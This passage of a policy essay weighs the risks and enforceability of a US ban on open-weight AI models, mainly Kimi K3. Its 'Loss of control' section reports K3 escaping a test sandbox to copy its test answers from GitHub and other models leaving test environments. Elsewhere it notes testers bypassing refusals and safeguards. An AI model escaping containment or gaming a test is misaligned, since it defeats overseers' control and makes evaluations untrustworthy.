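| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Clark wrote in July that the gap was shrinking, and UK AISI's figures supported this. But Epoch's general estimate of the gap grew slightly, from three months to four, and its October result for cyber is at the top of UK AISI's July range. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has started to widen again. A lag of roughly four to eight months is a reasonable summary of all the estimates.

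These figures are for the largest open models, which most people cannot run at home. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because such models are expensive to run and fine-tune. That protection is temporary, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year or less.

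### Cyberattack

Kimi K3 is the best-studied powerful open model, because governments tested it before its developer, Moonshot, published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the planned release.

ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

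K3 did better on "The Last Ones", reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models did so six or seven times out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

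A real company may be a harder target than the simulated network, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had built in for the attacker. The assessment was also preliminary. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests the two institutes could run, and they estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wide margin of error.

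The difference in test scores between K3 and the much better closed models overstates how much better off a criminal would be with a closed model, so it doesn't establish that K3 added little danger. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, and the public versions have those safeguards on. K3 attempted every kind of attack the testers asked for. A criminal therefore had a choice between a weaker model that would help and a stronger one that might refuse, with a company watching the account. The size of the overstatement depends on how well closed models' safeguards work in practice, which is hard to measure.

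The safeguards on other open models also did little to stop testers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. No one had to alter the weights to get these results, though doing so would have made refusals even easier to remove.

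Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one full-length attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Low prices matter most to criminals who attack many targets and need only a few to be badly defended.

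When developers fix a security flaw in an open-source program such as the Firefox browser, the corrected code can be public before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack people who are still waiting for the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

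Skilled people could already do this kind of work, so the marginal risk from open-weight models is that they make it cheaper and reduce the skill it requires. Closed models may be able to do it too, but their providers could notice. Software makers can reduce the danger by distributing updates sooner after they publish a fix.

K3's weakness at hacking may come from its training data, according to The Decoder. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, K3 would have seen few examples of advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block them. In that case, a closed model's safeguards would also slow the spread of dangerous skills to models distilled from it. Nobody has tested this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models on cyber tasks than it was overall, which is some evidence against this as a general rule.

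### Biological weapons

AISI reports that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts on written biology tests that involve answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems that come up in the lab.

Open models can come close to closed ones on such tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model the company released in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model of the time on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. But DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well on the same questions. By the marginal-risk test, gpt-oss-120b therefore added much less risk than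 its score alone would suggest.

Written tests cannot show whether a novice could do the work by hand. Researchers tested this in a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026. Among those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who could not.

The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish the sequence, but it can't rule out a large effect. The percentages correspond to about four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the other group. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Because so few people finished, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a cut of nearly four-fifths in the success rate to almost a tripling, and the trial was unlikely to detect anything but a very large benefit.

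The trial used models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have since overtaken the leading general models of that time. Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 150 of GPT-5 from August 2025. The index does not measure biology separately, but a result from mid-2025 is still weak reassurance about models that anyone could download a year later. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

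The danger also depends on who the attacker is. The trial did not cover trained biologists, who would need less help with practical work and might benefit more from a model's advice. Zhang argues that evaluators should state in advance what skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time they assume an attacker has. Otherwise two studies of the same model can appear to disagree because they tested different people.

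In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a state programme can hire people who already know how to work in a laboratory.

Other evidence shows whether models will discuss biological weapons, but not whether their answers would help. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* describes how Mindgard, a security company, got two Kimi models to discuss biological weapons. Mindgard did not establish that the information would work. These findings show that the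 safeguards are weaker, which would matter a great deal if the models' advice were useful.

UK AISI and CAISI did not test K3's biological abilities in their joint assessment in July. K3 is the model at the centre of the American argument over a ban, and Amodei thinks biology is the field in which defence is hardest.

### Loss of control

In August 2026, the US company Frontier Security reported that K3 had got out of a test environment meant to cut it off from the internet. The environment blocked incoming connections but not outgoing ones. K3 found this gap and used it to copy the answers to its test from the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, K3 did not attack any outside website or service.

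Closed models had done similar things, and sometimes worse. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also left badly configured test environments, and some then interacted with real systems outside. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But in the tests that Frontier Security compared with its own, the American companies used unreleased models or had deliberately lowered the safeguards, whereas K3 was a public model that anyone could run.

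The K3 incident shows that a public model will get around the limits of a test to reach its goal, but not that openness caused this. Openness does make it harder to respond, because Moonshot cannot correct or switch off other people's copies. But K3 needs far more computing power than a laptop has, and whoever owned the machines running a copy could turn it off if they noticed a problem.

Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks, but say they will add it if later evidence shows that open release makes it worse. Z.ai's part in their paper gives them an interest in judging that the evidence doesn't yet show this, but the judgement is fair so far. Incidents in test environments are evidence of how models behave, but there have been no good comparisons of what happens when people use open and closed models outside those environments.

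### Recorded attacks

Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues conclude from security analyses by AI companies, which can see what their own customers do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, mostly without human help. Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its own service and then banned the accounts. According to Mint, the company has also said that it disrupted attempts to use one of its models for activity that could support biological weapons development.

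Attacks with open-weight models are harder to find, but at least one is well documented. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malicious software that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. CERT-UA linked the software, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28. Once on a victim's computer, it used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to write commands for collecting information and copying documents.

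A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so Qwen probably added little to the harm. The attackers' software sent its requests to Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so investigators had something to trace and Hugging Face had a chance to block the requests. Neither would have been possible if the attackers had run the model on their own machines.

A short list of recorded attacks is weak evidence that open models are safe. Tse and colleagues point out that developers cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source. Investigators may also find the damage, or even the malicious code, without learning that a model helped produce it.

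If closed models are easier to monitor than open ones, the public record will understate the share of attacks that use open models. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open models on their own machines. If providers detect 30 per cent of the first group and investigators identify the model in 2 per cent of the second, the public record will contain 30 attacks with closed models and two with open ones. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

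The missing evidence does not show that there are many hidden attacks either. A sharp rise in successful computer break-ins would be visible even if nobody could identify the models used, and an epidemic started with a biological weapon would be even harder to miss. But a few years without a rare disaster are only weak evidence about whether its yearly probability is one in a hundred or one in a million.

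### Past releases and future ones

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify broad restrictions on open weights, as did the NTIA. Much of the evidence since then is consistent with that view of the models they considered. Most open models arrived after closed ones with the same abilities, and the one randomised biology trial found no clear benefit to novices. Tse and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report, add that the benefits of openness may outweigh the extra risk.

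Amodei's concern about engineered viruses is mainly about more powerful models. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive proof, serious harm may happen first. Waiting is riskier than usual with open weights because a release can't be undone.

Better testing may not settle how much danger open-weight models add. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also notes that marginal risk is difficult to compare across studies unless they use the same baseline for what attackers could do without the new model. A release that beats every public open model will appear to add a lot of risk if the baseline includes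 only those models, but may appear to add almost none if it also includes closed models and assumes that criminals can get around their safeguards.

Past releases are a poor guide to when open models will catch up if the leading models improve suddenly. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever measured. With a lag of six to seven months, open models would reach the same abilities in October or November, but UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open developers would repeat those jumps on that schedule.

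The institute treats the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix their weaknesses. Six months is enough for a software company to fix many flaws, if its customers install the updates. If Amodei is right that a defence against an engineered virus takes years to roll out, six months would be far too short.

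## Could a ban be enforced?

Once a model's weights are public, a government can still stop most ordinary companies from using it, but probably not a foreign state or a well-funded criminal gang. Whether it can stop casual offenders depends largely on the model's size. Someone who needs 32 expensive chips to run a model usually has to rent them from a company that a government can regulate, but a small enough model can run on the person's own laptop.

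Claims about whether a ban could be enforced are predictions, because the United States has not tried a general ban. As of October 2026, it had not even put the Chinese developers on the Entity List (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). The available evidence comes from how people obtain and run models now, and from what happened when governments tried to stop online piracy.

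### The developer

A ban would be easiest to enforce against domestic developers. Prosecutors could identify the developer, and the release itself would prove the breach. Developers abroad would escape the ban, and so might anyone who leaked weights anonymously, as happened with the first LLaMA.

Governments have a lot of control over a model while it stays closed. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreigner could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic suspended access, and users could not keep running the models because nobody outside the company had a copy. Fable did not return until 1 July.

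Kimi K3 shows how quickly that control disappears. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The same day, seven companies were selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different hosts (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). vLLM, free software for running models, also had a working version for K3 that day. On 28 July, the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded four complete copies in about 32 minutes.

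### Hosting sites and file sharing

The US government could order an American site such as Hugging Face to delete a banned model. A breach would be easy to find because anyone can look at the site's pages. Hugging Face could also search for exact copies automatically by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents.

Altered copies are harder to find, because any change to a file changes its fingerprint. One example is Qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a compressed version of K3 on Hugging Face. K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", parts of the network that it uses 16 at a time, and Qtum deleted 64 of them to make its smallest version. A ban on K3 would presumably cover that version, but lawmakers would have to decide how much someone can change a model before it counts as a different one. Their decision could affect many models. Mondaq reports that about 40 per cent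 of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

Most people who upload a derivative say which model it is based on, so a site could catch those uploads. But someone who wanted to evade the ban could leave that information out.

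Some hosts are also outside American control. vLLM's deployment guide for K3 links to a copy on ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face. That copy was converted for Huawei's Ascend chips, so a user could download and run K3 without an American host or chip.

File sharing has no central host that a government could order to remove a file. With BitTorrent, each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. Participants can see one another's internet addresses, which is how copyright owners have traced people who share films. Police could catch careless people the same way, but they would mostly miss those who hide their addresses with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another computer.

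K3's size does not prevent people from copying it. Its files total 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 35 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second and would fit on a two-terabyte external drive. A person could keep the model for years while waiting for cheaper hardware to run it on.

### Hardware

The number of chips needed to run a model depends mostly on how many weights, or parameters, it has. K3 has 2.8 trillion, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A common type of accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic AI models use, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding K3's weights would therefore take at least 18 accelerators, and running the model would require additional memory. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes at four bits each and fits on a laptop.

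The real requirement for K3 is higher because four-bit formats store extra numbers for scaling the weights, and parts of the model are compressed less. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) measured the files at 1,561 gigabytes, which raises the minimum to 20 accelerators. Hyperstack used 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips because its software had to divide the model evenly, and K3's structure allowed a split across 16 or 32 chips but no number in between. With 16, each chip would have needed about 91 gibibytes for the weights alone, which is more memory than an H100 has.

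Newer chips have more memory, so running a model takes fewer of them. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), K3 "can barely fit" on a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and otherwise needs at least 16 B200s. A Hugging Face user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes a working setup with 16 H200s.

People can also shrink the model. Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of open models, reduced K3 to 594 gigabytes. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes how Alex Ziskind, a hardware enthusiast, ran a less compressed version on four linked Apple desktop computers.

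| Model | Size of the files | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven billion parameters, at four bits each | 3.5 GB | A laptop |
| K3, Qtum's smallest version | About 540 GB | One server with eight H100s and 2 TB of ordinary memory |
| K3, Unsloth's smallest version | 594 GB | An Nvidia DGX Station, or a Mac Studio linked to a second machine |
| K3, Ziskind's version | About 817 GB | Four Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each |
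| K3 as published | 1,561 GB | 32 H100s, 16 H200s, 16 B200s or 8 B300s |

Compressing a model makes it less accurate. Unsloth measured its smallest version at about 79 per cent accuracy and an 861-gigabyte version at about 90 per cent. These figures do not measure how well the compressed models can carry out a long cyberattack, where one early mistake can ruin the rest.

A ban would therefore be easier to enforce against K3 than against a small model, though a determined enthusiast can already run K3 at home. Few individuals own 32 H100s, so most people who wanted the full model would have to buy access from a company or rent its machines, and either would leave a record. A government could restrict a seven-billion-parameter model only through its developer and the hosting site, and neither could stop someone from running it once it was on their laptop.

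Smaller successors make a ban harder to enforce. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card caught up with the leading models within a year or less. If K3's abilities follow that pattern, a home computer could run a model that matches K3 by about the middle of 2027. A successor with 30 billion parameters would take up about 15 gigabytes and run on a good gaming card. Epoch's finding was about general performance, and small models might take longer to catch up on long attacks. Even so, a ban that controls access to large machines has to be renewed for each successor, and each successor needs fewer of those machines.

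### Cloud providers

A ban would be easy to enforce against cloud companies that sell access to particular models, because they advertise which models they have and an inspector could find a breach by reading their price lists. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer Chinese open models to their customers.

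K3's licence could also help with enforcement. Willison quotes a clause under which companies that sell access to models, and that have revenue above $20 million in a year including their affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A large host would therefore either have a contract that investigators could demand or be breaking the licence.

Renting out bare machines is harder to police. In Hyperstack's example, the customer opens an account, gives billing details, rents four machines and installs the model. Hyperstack would know who was paying and that they had rented 32 H100s. But many legitimate customers rent that many chips and download very large files. To know that the file was K3, a provider would have to inspect the customer's machines or require the customer to explain what they were for.

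A government could require cloud companies to check the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to run a banned model. These checks would deter some people and help investigators after an attack, but criminals could still use stolen identities or a provider abroad. Hyperstack, for example, ran its test in Canada, where an American order would not automatically apply.

### Companies and private machines

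A company that used a banned model would leave a lot of evidence in its invoices, code and emails, and its employees might report it. Investigators often would not need to search for this evidence. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere explained their use of Chinese models to Congress in 2026, although no ban applied to them at the time.

Officials can also pressure companies without a complete ban. Just Security lists several proposals, including emergency limits on commercial transactions, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure requirements, and hostile congressional hearings. A court might question the legal authority for some of these, but a cautious company may comply before anyone challenges them.

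It is much harder for outsiders to detect a company using a model on its own hardware. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. None of the data left the company, and the public knows about the analysis because Hugging Face chose to disclose it. Under a ban, a small firm with a few loyal employees could probably run a prohibited model this way without anyone finding out.

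When a model runs on a private machine, only the machine's owner can be held responsible, and police usually have no reason to search it. The text a model writes does not reliably identify it. K3, for example, sometimes calls itself Claude. Most possession cases would probably begin when police seized a computer while investigating another crime and found the model on it. A possession charge could be useful in such cases, especially if police found the model before the suspect had attacked anyone, but it would do little to help police find people whom nobody already suspected.

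### Peng, MacCarthy and Mollick

Tony Peng, who writes about AI, argues that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because weights spread around the world within minutes and bad actors abroad would download them. According to The Week's *AI*, the coalition of start-ups that wrote to the administration in July similarly argued that restrictions "wouldn't stop their proliferation" but would weaken American start-ups.

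Mark MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, quotes Peng and disagrees with him. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) supports a ban on models that fail a safety assessment but opposes a general ban on open models. He argues that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can cover all of these companies. He also points out that governments ban guns, child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement, although some people break those laws. In his view, a ban would drive dangerous models underground, and most companies and users would not want to get them there.

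Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI at work, argues that barring companies from using open-source models would be effective even though it would not stop private downloads.

MacCarthy is wrong that bad actors would have to use American platforms. They could use ModelScope, BitTorrent, a foreign cloud or their own machines. He partly concedes this later in the same article, where he calls offshore facilities and foreign users the real enforcement problem. But these other routes do not prove Peng right either, because a ban can be worth having even if some people evade it, depending on how many do and who they are.

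### Online piracy

MacCarthy gives no figures for his comparisons. Guns are a poor comparison for AI models because somebody has to make and deliver each gun, while copying a file costs almost nothing. Online piracy is a closer one, and economists have measured what happened when governments acted against it.

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared what users did before and after British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users moved to other piracy sites and to VPNs, and did not use legal services more. Blocking many sites at once worked better. After providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, the affected users pirated less and used paid legal services 7 to 12 per cent more. The results were similar for 19 sites blocked in 2013.

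Closing a piracy site completely has had mixed results. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, found that film studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent after the US government shut down Megaupload, which stored pirated films on its own servers. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me If You Can*, found that when German authorities closed kino.to, a popular streaming site, in 2011, its users quickly switched to other unlicensed sites, and piracy ended up spread over more of them than before.

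These results support MacCarthy's claim that imperfect enforcement can reduce use. They also suggest that deleting K3 only from Hugging Face would achieve little, because ModelScope and other hosts would still have it. A government would have to act against many hosts at about the same time, including some abroad.

The comparison with film piracy fails in two ways. Someone who pirates films needs a new one every week and can get caught or give up each time, but someone who wants a model needs to download it only once, which makes models harder to control. On the other hand, any computer can play a film, while K3 needs a great deal of hardware, so a government has a second chance to stop people after they download it. Governments don't get that second chance with small models, which need much less hardware.

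What counts as success also depends on the harm. If enforcement cuts piracy by 10 per cent, film companies get some of their money back, and it hardly matters which pirates stopped. The same is roughly true of fraud and other crimes that many people commit. But a ban meant to prevent a biological attack could stop nearly everyone and still fail because of one group.

### Firms, casual offenders and capable groups

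Mollick is right about ordinary firms. They have assets to lose, and they already consider the law when deciding how to use these models. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, treats legal obligations and risk tolerance as factors in choosing between hosting a model and buying access to it. Cursor was considering phasing out Chinese models even without a ban. A ban would also change the behaviour of many firms, since nearly half of the founders in a survey cited in Y Combinator's July letter used open-weight models in their products. Peng would agree that these companies would obey, but he and Amodei object that they are the wrong people to stop.

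MacCarthy's argument is strongest for casual offenders who want a large model. On release day, most of the hosts offering K3 on OpenRouter charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. At those prices, a request with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost 45 cents. If those hosts had to stop, a casual offender might have to rent 32 chips from Hyperstack at $64 an hour and know how to make four machines work together, and many would give up.

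Others would go to Moonshot, which sells access to K3 itself at the same price. The United States could try to block Moonshot's website and stop payments to it, but some users would get around these measures, as in the piracy cases. Moonshot can at least monitor its own customers, if it wants to. The ban would barely affect a casual offender who can manage with a small model. A seven-billion-parameter model takes less than five minutes to download on the home connection that needs 35 hours for K3.

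Peng is right that a ban would not keep the model from capable states and criminal groups. A state can buy its own hardware or already has it, and Chinese agencies could get K3 from Moonshot directly. Successful criminals can afford to rent hardware. According to Uren, the US Justice Department says the hacking group Scattered Spider has carried out more than 100 break-ins and collected over $100 million in ransom. Running K3 on Hyperstack's 32 chips for a 30-day month would cost about $46,000, less than 0.05% of that ransom. A ban might force such a group to use a less convenient provider or a false identity, which could occasionally help police catch someone.

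A ban on publishing weights would have worked against these groups too, unless they could steal them. But the United States could not impose such a ban on Moonshot. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, and he thinks Washington would have more leverage if every developer had to follow American safety rules to sell in the American market.

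## What legal limits would a ban meet?

Under current law, the president probably can't impose a general ban on open-weight models. Export controls cover things that leave the United States and mostly don't apply to files that anyone can download. Emergency powers can reach foreign products, but Congress has excluded "informational materials" from them. Congress could pass a new law, but opponents would challenge it under the First Amendment, and no court has decided whether model weights count as speech. A law limited to models with measured, dangerous abilities would have a fair chance of surviving, and a better one than a ban on every Chinese model.

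### Export controls and published files

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Sending a file abroad can be an export. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can also be an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

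BIS's regulations do not apply to most published information and software, meaning material that the public can get and is free to pass on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exclusion to the First Amendment value of free access to information. The exclusion also makes practical sense, because a licence requirement can't keep a foreign government from getting something it can download. Oddly, though, an American developer might need a licence to send secret weights to one company in Beijing but could post the same weights publicly without one. China's draft Announcement 48 has the same inconsistency.

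The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American export control on AI model weights, and it kept to this principle. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", where "dual-use" means useful for both civilian and military purposes. The rule excluded all open-weight models, and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks.

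*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, calls the control largely symbolic because of these exemptions. That is fair if the control was meant to limit open models, but it could still have affected where American companies sent their secret weights. It had little chance to do so, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

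BIS could narrow the exclusion for published files, since it wrote the exclusion into its own regulations. In 2020 it narrowed the exclusion for computer files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make a gun. Those files stay under export control even after someone posts them online. A machine can also use model weights directly, so BIS could try the same approach for the weights of models above some level of ability. American developers would then need permission to publish those weights, which would raise the First Amendment problem discussed below.

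Even that change would do little about copies already in circulation. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

### The directive of June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department restricted in June 2026, were closed. Harvard Law Review suggested that Anthropic might be able to use the exclusion for widely distributed software, but this seems doubtful because no customer received the models' files. The better objection to the restrictions was that Anthropic hadn't exported anything.

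Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly. The letter covered all foreigners, including those living in the United States without permanent residency and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

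Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

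The letter applied worldwide, to a Canadian office worker as much as to a Russian spy. The regulation on military intelligence was a poor basis for such an order because it concerns particular countries.

Both grounds also depended on treating use of a model as an export. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using cloud software from abroad was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover remote use.

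The government had two possible replies. One was that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because a foreign company can use distillation to copy much of what the model can do. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

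The government could also have argued that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, if they contain information needed to build something like a cyberattack tool. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. The argument would reasonably support restricting particular answers, but the letter restricted whole models.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made Fable work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

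Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. War on the Rocks quotes its claim that the directive exceeded "every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". On 26 June a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos, and on 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on the claim.

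The government kept a closed model off the market for more than two weeks on doubtful authority, because Anthropic obeyed before the courts could decide. A similar letter might delay an American developer about to publish weights, but the developer would have a strong case that BIS's rules let people publish without a licence.

### Imports and emergency powers

Export law is an awkward way to restrict Chinese models, because Americans are receiving the files, not sending them. Downloading Moonshot's K3 sends the company no American technology, so putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not in itself make it illegal to download or run the model. A listing would hinder Moonshot by cutting it off from American suppliers, and it might lead cautious companies to drop K3. Reports that a listing would "in effect" bar American firms from using Chinese models make more sense as predictions of that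 caution than as descriptions of the law.

The president has more power over foreign products under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury uses this law for most sanctions. If it sanctioned Moonshot, American companies could no longer pay Moonshot or contract with it. Large hosts of K3 need a separate agreement with the company, so this would be a serious problem for them. The same sanction on Z.ai would have less effect, because anyone can use GLM-5.2 under its standard open licence without a further agreement.

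Sanctions that prohibit payments to a developer are easier to defend than a ban on its files. Under the Berman Amendment of 1988, the president can't use the emergency powers behind sanctions to restrict the import or export of informational materials, even indirectly. Congress gave books, films and recordings as examples, and later added that the format does not matter.

It is an open question whether model weights qualify as informational materials. They resemble a recording in that they are a file of information that is complete before anyone downloads it, but people use them to run a system rather than read them. Legion argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, but that argument ended when its case did.

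The closest precedent is the Trump administration's 2020 attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok under the 1977 Act. Two federal judges blocked the ban, partly because TikTok carries informational materials. Model weights fit that description less easily than videos and messages do, so the government would have a better argument for banning them.

Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019 under the same Act, lets the Commerce Department prohibit deals involving information technology from foreign adversaries. Harvard Law Review called the order a bad fit for Fable because it was designed for imports, but its focus on imports makes it a better fit for K3. In 2024 Commerce used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky sold a product and kept updating it, whereas K3 is a free file that an American can get from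 another American. A court would have to decide whether the order covers such sharing and whether the Berman Amendment protects the file.

### Are weights speech?

A new act of Congress would avoid most of these problems, since Congress can change its own statutes, but it would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts apply strict scrutiny when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must then show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means, and it usually loses. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny when a law is aimed at something else and restricts speech only as a side effect. The government then needs an important interest, and the law must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

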